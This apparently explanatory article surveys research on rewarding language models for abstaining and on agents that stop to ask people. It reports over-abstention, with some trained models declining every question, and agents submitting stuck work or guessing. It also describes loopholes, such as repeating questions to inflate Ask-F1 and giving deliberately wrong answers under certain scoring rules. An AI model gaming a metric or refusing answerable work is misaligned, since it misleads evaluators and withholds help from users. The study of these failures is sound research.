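A score used as a reward in training changes the model directly, whereas a test score can influence it only through the developers who read it. Reinforcement learning has a model answer a question several times, scores each response, and makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is plain accuracy, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Since 2025, several groups have instead penalized wrong answers and measured whether models learn to abstain on the right questions.

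### Learning the phrase

R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model to abstain without using rewards. A developer finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate the edited set. The labels are based on what the model got right or wrong before this training, and a model can learn to imitate the phrase without learning when to use it.

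*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a strict version of R-Tuning. The researchers sampled 256 responses to each question in CRAG, a set of factual questions, and trained the model to answer "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. On school maths problems, the share the model solved fell from 83.0% without R-Tuning to 2.4% with it, and the model declined 91.3%. Only about a quarter of the answers it still gave were right, so it wasn't just declining the hard problems and answering the easy ones.

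### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on fixed labels, because the model is scored on new responses as it improves. Wei and colleagues' reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. More generally, a wrong answer can cost L, as in the exam rule, which puts the break-even confidence at L/(1 + L). Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to one question, with some randomness.
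2. A program or a second model marks each response right, wrong or abstaining.
3. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward.
4. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely.

Here are three possible groups of eight responses, with L = 1:

| Group | Average reward | Right answer, relative to average | Abstention | Wrong answer |
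|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstaining | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 right, 6 wrong | −0.50 | +1.50 | – | −0.50 |

Training discourages abstention in the first group and encourages it in the second. In general, it encourages abstention when the share of right answers among the model's attempted answers is below L/(1 + L). This share is a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right, so the model doesn't have to state a confidence or do any arithmetic.

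The third group shows a weakness. If no response abstains, training has no abstention to reinforce, however large the penalty. If all eight abstain, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Always answering and always abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small open models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The last two columns give the percentages right, wrong and abstained.

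| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, option offered | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At the lowest reward for abstaining (r), both models answered every question. At the highest, r = 0.3, Granite answered none. Granite gets about half the questions right, so answering them all would earn it roughly zero per question on average, while declining them all would earn 0.3. When r was 0, 71% of the answers it gave were right, so it had some ability to choose which questions to answer. But the same behaviour at r = 0.3 would have earned 0.32 per question, hardly more than declining everything. Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly and was better at choosing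 which to answer, and it earned about 0.50.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. The Qwen results in the table support this conclusion less strongly. Rewards of −0.25 and 0 left at least as many errors as giving the untrained model the option to abstain. Only a reward of 0.3 clearly reduced errors, and it also lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

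On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training and on none afterwards, because it almost never produced an abstention for training to reinforce. The researchers therefore tried a form of R-Tuning first. After further training with r = −0.5, the model declined 44% of the problems and solved 21%, whereas the untrained model had solved 46%. It was also less accurate than the untrained model on the problems it answered.

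Another warm-up replaced a random 30% of the medical answers with "I don't know". With r = 0, Granite then declined 73% of the questions, answered 13% correctly and answered 14% incorrectly. The answers it gave were correct about as often as when it answered every question, so it had learned to say "I don't know" without learning which questions to decline.

### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, vary L and call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried to get the same effect by prompting. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points, but the models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply to an ambiguous problem about salaries, but then gave a wrong answer. The newer models in Kalai and colleagues'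 tests adjusted more to a stated penalty, though still too little.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. With L = 0, the model answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With L = 1, it got 77.5% right, declined 19.5%, and got the remaining 3% or so wrong. It declined hard puzzles far more often than easy ones. With L = 20, it declined every puzzle.

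At a penalty of 20, the model trained with L = 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle, so it would have done better than a model that declined everything, which scores 0. The L = 10 model came close to declining everything itself. It declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%. A likely explanation for constant abstention is that a severe penalty makes declining the best choice while the model is still bad at the task. If it then stops answering altogether, it has no right answers to learn from.

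Even the L = 1 model declined many puzzles it could solve. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each declined question up to 64 times, abstentions fell to 0.5% and correct answers rose to 92.5%. About four in five of the new answers were therefore correct.

They also trained Qwen3.5 4B on difficult maths problems. The last three columns below apply different penalties to the same results, per 100 problems.

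| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 5 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 77.0 | 31.3 | −25.9 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 81.4 | 56.4 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 79.7 | 55.5 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 76.6 | 55.7 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60.1 | 49.1 | 35.4 |

Raising the training penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five errors per 100 problems but also lost one right answer. At higher penalties, the models lost many more right answers for each error avoided. When scored with a penalty of 5, the model trained with a penalty of 1 did as well as the one trained with a penalty of 5. Matching the training penalty to the scoring penalty clearly helped only at 10. These results may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which saved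 version of each model to report and to measure its performance.

A single model that adjusts to any stated penalty would be more convenient than five separate ones. The researchers tried to train one by varying the penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used the fixed +1, 0, −1 reward on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained both on CRAG and compared the results with prompting, imitation of the right answers, R-Tuning and other kinds of reinforcement learning. With retrieved documents to consult, Llama's results on CRAG included:

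| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Imitating right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Compared with training that rewarded only right answers, TruthRL produced about four fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. It declined 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer, while some other methods gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

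The behaviour carried over to three question sets not used in training. When given documents, Llama had an average net score of 25.6 over all four sets with TruthRL, compared with −16.4 with prompting. But in 5 of the 12 tests on unfamiliar sets (three sets, two models, with and without documents), TruthRL's net score was below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Four of these five tests were on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps.

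Wei and colleagues also tried −0.5 and +0.5 as rewards for abstaining and found that 0 worked best. The net score they used to compare them also gives abstentions 0, which favours that choice. If an abstention were worth half a mark, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The model trained with +0.5 still answered two-thirds of the questions, whereas Granite stopped answering at +0.3, so a reward that works for one model and task can fail for another.

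### Paying for honest confidence

A developer can instead train a model to state its confidence and leave the decision to abstain until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

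c − (q − c)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)².

In the last form, the subtracted square is positive unless q = p, so the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For an answer that is 80% likely to be right, stating 80% gives an expected reward of 0.64, while stating 100% gives 0.60.

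Not every penalty for inaccurate probabilities has this second property. The Brier score alone, like calibration error, would give the best possible score to a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness fixes this for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would still earn more than an honest answer that was less than about 65% likely to be right.

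Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model trained with RLCR was 62.1% accurate, about the same as the 63.0% from ordinary reinforcement learning, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37. On six other datasets, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 40 before either kind of training. A gap of 21 points would still badly mislead a user who relied on the model's stated confidence.

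They also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. On HotpotQA, RLCR was slightly better than the judge, and its advantage was clearer on the other datasets. On maths, the judge was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67. RLCR matched the judge after a warm-up on written analyses of uncertainty, but its average accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. The researchers suspect the warm-up made the model lose some of its knowledge.

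Mohamadi and colleagues compared their maths models, trained with Reinforced Hesitation, with an RLCR-style model that answered only when its stated confidence was above the break-even level. The two approaches scored about the same when the penalty for an error was zero or one mark. At a penalty of 10, Reinforced Hesitation scored about 19 points more per 100 problems. Part of that gap came from taking the RLCR model's stated confidence literally. With a cut-off of 83% instead of the theoretical 91%, that model would have scored about six points more. A developer can choose such a cut-off from labelled data without retraining.

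### A trained model or a separate filter

These experiments don't show whether a developer needs to retrain the model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training with filtering on the same open model, Qwen3 14B. They stated a confidence threshold t and scored a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85.

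For the first approach, they trained the model with this reward at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. They tried four variants, training each three times with different random seeds. In one variant, they gave the model every question at all three thresholds. In another, they did the same but kept the penalty at 0.75 to test whether varying it mattered.

In the second approach, the original model always gave its best answer, and a filter then released or withheld it. The simplest filter used P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is true, which the researchers corrected using 500 labelled questions. The learned filter used the same kind of score, but the researchers first generated four answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained a small add-on to the model to predict which were right. They trained three versions with different random seeds and corrected each on the same 500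 questions.

All the training data came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, which is based on questions people typed into Google. The test thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, had not appeared in training. Scores below are per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds, and a perfect system would score 25.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
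|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Trained, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.7 |
| Trained, all three thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

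The model abstained much more often after training, but on TriviaQA even the best trained variant had a lower average score than the simple filter. The differences between the trained variants were also unreliable, as varying the penalty raised the TriviaQA score with two seeds and lowered it with the third. The learned filter beat the simple one by 1.6 to 2.0 points with all three seeds.

Extra labels alone don't explain the learned filter's advantage, because a control that was given the same 8,000 labelled answers but could only rescale the simple filter's score didn't improve. The learned filter had become better at recognising right answers, with an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.78 for the simple filter.

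**New thresholds.** Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the share of TriviaQA questions the trained models answered by only about two percentage points, whether or not the reward had varied with the threshold. The learned filter went from answering 41% to answering 21%. The filter has an easier task because it only has to compare its probability with a different number, while the trained model has to change its behaviour in response to a number in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues' single model also did this poorly.

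Terven and colleagues identify one reason. If the model answers in every sampled response to a question, changing the threshold changes all the rewards by the same amount. Training subtracts the group's average reward, which removes that change, so the model learns nothing about the threshold. It can learn from the penalty only on questions where it answers in some samples and abstains in others.

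**A new dataset.** To score above zero, a system must be right more often than the threshold requires. The learned filter managed this on TriviaQA but not on NQ-Open:

| Dataset | Threshold | Simple filter: answered | Right among answers | Learned filter: answered | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 40.2% | 77.0% | 40.9% | 83.8% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 0.1% | 2 of 2 | 20.9% | 88.7% |
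| NQ-Open | 65% | 21.2% | 36.8% | 14.7% | 54.3% |
| NQ-Open | 85% | 0.2% | 0 of 1 | 4.3% | 66.2% |

The learned filter still ranked NQ-Open answers better than the simple filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. But its probabilities were too high because the researchers had calibrated them on TriviaQA and deliberately didn't recalibrate them for NQ-Open. As a result, the learned filter scored above zero on TriviaQA but not on NQ-Open. Recalibrating on labelled NQ-Open questions might have fixed this, but the study didn't test it.

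Strict marking accounts for some of the shortfall. A program marked an answer right only if it matched an accepted wording. One of the researchers reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting those labels raised the learned filter's NQ-Open score from −1.2 to −0.4, with a margin of error that includes zero. Its advantage on TriviaQA hardly changed. The same marking determined the rewards, so training may have penalized some right answers.

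The results don't show that filters are better in general, because each trained model learned from only 504 questions, gave very short answers and wrote no reasoning. The learned filters used 2,000 questions but took less computing time, about 0.6 hours per run compared with two for the trained models. TruthRL used different training data and a language model to grade answers, which may explain its larger gains, but Wei and colleagues didn't compare it with a calibrated filter on the untrained model.

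If a developer is using reinforcement learning anyway, a reward that includes a penalty is still much better than one without. In earlier runs by Terven and colleagues, adding the penalty raised scores at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80 by 13 to 45 points per 100 questions, compared with rewarding right answers alone. Three models improved on both datasets, although all three still scored below zero on NQ-Open. For a fixed model, a calibrated filter takes fewer resources and is worth trying first. It can also check the answers of a model trained to abstain.

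### Frontier models

These studies trained open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Mohamadi and colleagues note that companies use reinforcement learning to train frontier reasoning models but have not documented the reward functions. Most of the TruthRL researchers worked at Meta, so at least one large developer has studied such rewards, but this does not mean its products use them.

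Outsiders can observe only how often the finished models abstain. A penalty for wrong answers could explain why ChatGPT Astra declined many more of the Arctic questions than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, but so could imitation training, a hidden instruction or a separate filter.

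## Agents that stop and ask a person (from 2025)

When a model abstains, the question stays unanswered. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching files, running programs and filling in forms, so it can instead stop partway, ask a person a question and continue with the answer. Escalating to a person can let the agent complete a task it would otherwise fail.

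Deciding whether to stop and ask a person is harder than deciding whether to leave an exam question blank. A wrong assumption early in a task can spoil everything that follows, and some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone. But every question takes up someone's time, and an agent that asked about every detail would save its user little work. Researchers have mostly studied the burden of questions and of failed tasks. Irreversible harm is harder to test. Zhu and Cai point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that evidence about recovery from errors often comes from settings that researchers can reset.

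### When an answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that takes 30 actions to build a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure how much such delays reduce success, they removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a chosen point in the run. The results table gives the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, on a test whose tasks take 6 to 20 actions.

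| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input (such as a data source) missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal gets nearly the full benefit of clarification only if it finds out within its first action or two. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through the task. The evidence for that is thin, because the gain at the 30% and 50% marks is only three points and each figure rests on at most 28 combinations of task and model. They also state that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their own results on software repairs, supplying a missing rule at the 90% mark still raised success from 56% to 68%.

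In 300 other sessions, the agents could ask for the missing information themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but that seems harsh because every task was missing information.

### A threshold for acting alone

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied the simplest case, a single decision. The agent makes a prediction, then either acts on it or passes the decision to a person. The person's labour costs c_ℓ, a wrong action costs a larger amount c_w, and a right action costs nothing. If the prediction has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. If the person is always right, escalating is cheaper when p is below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w, which is Chow's rule with labour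 as the cost of a rejection. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure. For an irreversible action whose failure costs 50 times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 98%.

If the person is right only with probability a, the threshold drops to a − c_ℓ/c_w, as in learning to defer. For example, if c_w is four times c_ℓ and the person is right 90% of the time, the agent should escalate when its own probability of being right is below 65%, instead of 75%.

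The researchers used real records of whether guests cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether crowd workers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They separately report a fifth dataset, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars. The assumption that the person is infallible suits the film ratings, since viewers know their own taste, but not the hotel bookings, because no manager knows for certain who will cancel.

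DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act or escalate. They fitted a line to each model's choices to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. If that accuracy is the model's threshold, the formula gives the cost ratio at which its behaviour would be right.

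| Model | Escalates half the time at an accuracy of | Implied cost of an error, relative to a person's time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | – |

(The last column is calculated from the one before it. A value above 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy.)

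A model with a low threshold tends to act alone, although the paper's introduction mistakenly states the reverse. None of the thresholds is wrong in itself, because these prompts didn't state any costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing its instructions. Model size doesn't predict the direction of the change, since the larger Qwen model escalated more than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less.

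The researchers estimated how accurate each model believed itself to be by removing the hint and finding the accuracy on the fitted curve that matched the model's new escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of comments. Because belief is inferred from behaviour, a model that escalated for some other reason would be counted as doubting its answer.

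The researchers then set the cost ratio at four and counted how often two of the models made the cheaper choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the films, which were not in the training examples. But when the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own chance of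 being right, and few real tasks provide that number.

### HiL-Bench

An agent in the middle of a task also has to notice that something is missing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI test this with 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task. A blocker may be a missing fact, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. One query is for "quick pit stops" but doesn't define quick, and another is for schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

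Agents couldn't work around the blockers. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model did well once it had all the missing information. Agents discover many blockers only as they explore. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not inspect the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

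To get help, the agent calls a tool named ask_human. A fixed language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles the question instead of a person, comparing it with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

The main score, Ask-F1, combines two rates. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of blockers that it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

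Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has three blockers and the agent asks four questions. Two of the questions are relevant, and they resolve two blockers. Precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/3 = 0.67 and Ask-F1 is 0.57. An agent that needed 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers would have a recall of 0.80 but an Ask-F1 of only 0.145.

The results for the four main models in April 2026 were as follows. "Passed" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

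| Model | Database: passed with full information | Passed with ask_human | Ask-F1 | Software: passed with full information | Passed with ask_human | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

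The drop in passes is steep partly because an agent fails if it leaves even one blocker unresolved. Claude resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, which have four each on average. If it resolved each one independently with that probability, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. That is close to its actual pass rate, so an agent can find most of the missing information and still fail most tasks.

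The GPT models rarely asked questions and usually failed by acting on false beliefs. When told to find mentorship badges, for example, GPT-5.4 searched for badges of any kind. Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks (6.6 per task), but only 36% were relevant. Trinh and colleagues say that Claude tends to recognise that it is stuck and submit its work anyway. They base this on a small number of cases, including 8 of the 20 database failures they classed as pursuing the wrong goal when Claude could have asked.

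### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a question that resolved a new one added 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. As with exam marks, asking raised the expected reward whenever the chance of resolving a new blocker was above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. This low threshold makes sense for models that ask too little, but it would be a poor choice if each question interrupted a busy person.

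Training raised precision, recall and the pass rate on 30 held-out tasks in each field. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that knowing when to ask is a general skill, but the model may instead have learned what kind of question the simulated human accepts, since the same tool answered in both fields. Every task contained blockers, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking when its instructions are complete.

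Commercial models have since improved far more. In a June 2026 copy of Scale Labs' results page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the best model passed 27.7% of all tasks. By late October, the page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The October scores have no metric label, but they appear to be the same pass rate. The top score falls within the 75% to 89% that the April models reached with full information, so the paper's claim that no frontier model comes close to that level no longer holds. But the list omits Ask-F1, and the pass rate doesn't penalize questions, so a model could have reached 80% either by asking good questions or just by asking many.

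### Cheap and broad questions

Ask-F1 does penalize extra questions, but the penalty depends on the agent's score. If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, Ask-F1 is twice the number of relevant questions divided by the number of questions plus the number of blockers. One more question then raises the score on average if its chance of resolving a blocker is more than half the current score, as with a guess under SimpleQA's F-score. The agent with 0.57 should ask a fifth question if its chance of success is above 29%, while an agent with 0.20 should ask if the chance is above 10%, even though the person's time is worth the same in both cases.

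Repeating questions is an easier way to raise the score. Precision counts every question that targets a blocker as relevant, even if the tool has already answered it. In the worked example, an agent that asked each of its two good questions two more times would have six relevant questions out of eight. Its precision would rise to 0.75 and its Ask-F1 to 0.71, although it had learned nothing new. The training reward closes this loophole by deducting 0.1 for a duplicate, and the test could do so by counting duplicates as irrelevant.

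In HiL-Bench, the tool rejects general requests for more detail and answers at most one blocker per question, even if the question covers several. These rules prevent an agent from asking for everything at once, but they also penalize grouping a few short questions into one message, which many users would welcome. An agent that put three questions in one message would get one answer, whereas sending them separately would get it three answers and a perfect score.

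### What an interruption costs

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measure the burden on the user more directly. A language model rates how easy each question is to read, r, from 0 to 20, and how much the agent needed to ask it, v, from 0 to 10. The cost of the question is

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

The penalty is 1.2 units for a clear and necessary question (r = 18, v = 9) and 2.3 units for a muddled one whose answer the agent could have looked up (r = 10, v = 2).

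To check this measure, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation that scored higher on the measure more tiring in 75% of their answers. The value rating alone matched their judgments almost as well, at 73.6%, while counting the words in the questions did little better than chance, so needless questions tired the annotators more than long ones did.

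This measure has the opposite bias on bundling, because each message counts as one question. Three separate questions count for at least 3 units, and a single message containing all three never counts for more than that. The researchers suggest that later tests could limit the individual questions within a message.

Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions eight models could ask in customer-service and shopping tasks. With no limit, the models asked 2.8 questions per session and earned an average reward of 49.4 out of 100.

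| Question limit | Reduction in cost to the user | Reward lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The paper highlights that agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward when their questions were limited. The last column is more informative because agents earned much of that reward without asking anything. Some models also used their questions much better than others. In telecom support with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

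When one person supervises several agents, a question from one delays answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with separate costs for notifying the person, answering, searching and each period that a task remains unfinished. An agent can search old records for a missing fact instead of asking. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that also fails, the third has a 14% chance, so after a few failures it is better to ask.

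When an agent should ask depends on its other work as well as its uncertainty about the fact. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the person can reply while it works. But its other work also means that its question may be able to wait while the person helps an agent with nothing else to do. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task separately is always optimal. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three simpler rules. They assume that the person's answers are always right and that the chance of finding each fact is known to the system, so the improvement in an office would probably be smaller.

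Some products already let agents keep working while they wait for an answer. *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, says that in the coding tool Codex the model can ask a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on "sensible assumptions where appropriate". This saves the user time, but if the user overlooks a question, the model may guess the answer.

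### Simulated and real people

In HiL-Bench, as in the tests by Gulati and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, software simulates the person. The HiL-Bench simulation replies at once and has every answer, whereas real people can be slow, tired, mistaken or unsure what they want. Real people can also be more helpful, because a colleague will often work out what the agent needs from a slightly misdirected question. In a check against human annotators, the HiL-Bench tool recognised 91% of the questions they considered relevant, so about one relevant question in eleven would have got no answer.

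Changing how a simulated user behaves can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that checks each proposed question against a record of what the user has already said. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, this check raised the reward by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the tests' original instructions to the simulated user. Nobody knows which kind of user is more realistic, so the researchers recommend testing both.

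Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities. One of its experiments forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task. Task completion didn't clearly improve in any of four groups of tasks, and the agent took more steps in all four. In the largest group, completion went from 58.2% to 54.9%, a change that chance could explain, while the average number of steps rose from 37 to 50.

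Evidence from real users is scarce. The annotators who rated Zhang and colleagues' conversations read transcripts and never had to answer an agent while busy with something else. Anthropic has studied millions of interactions with its own systems, including the coding agent Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often when something looked wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These counts show that people work with agents that ask, but not how many of the questions were necessary or how many necessary ones the agent failed to ask.

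### Asking a stronger model instead

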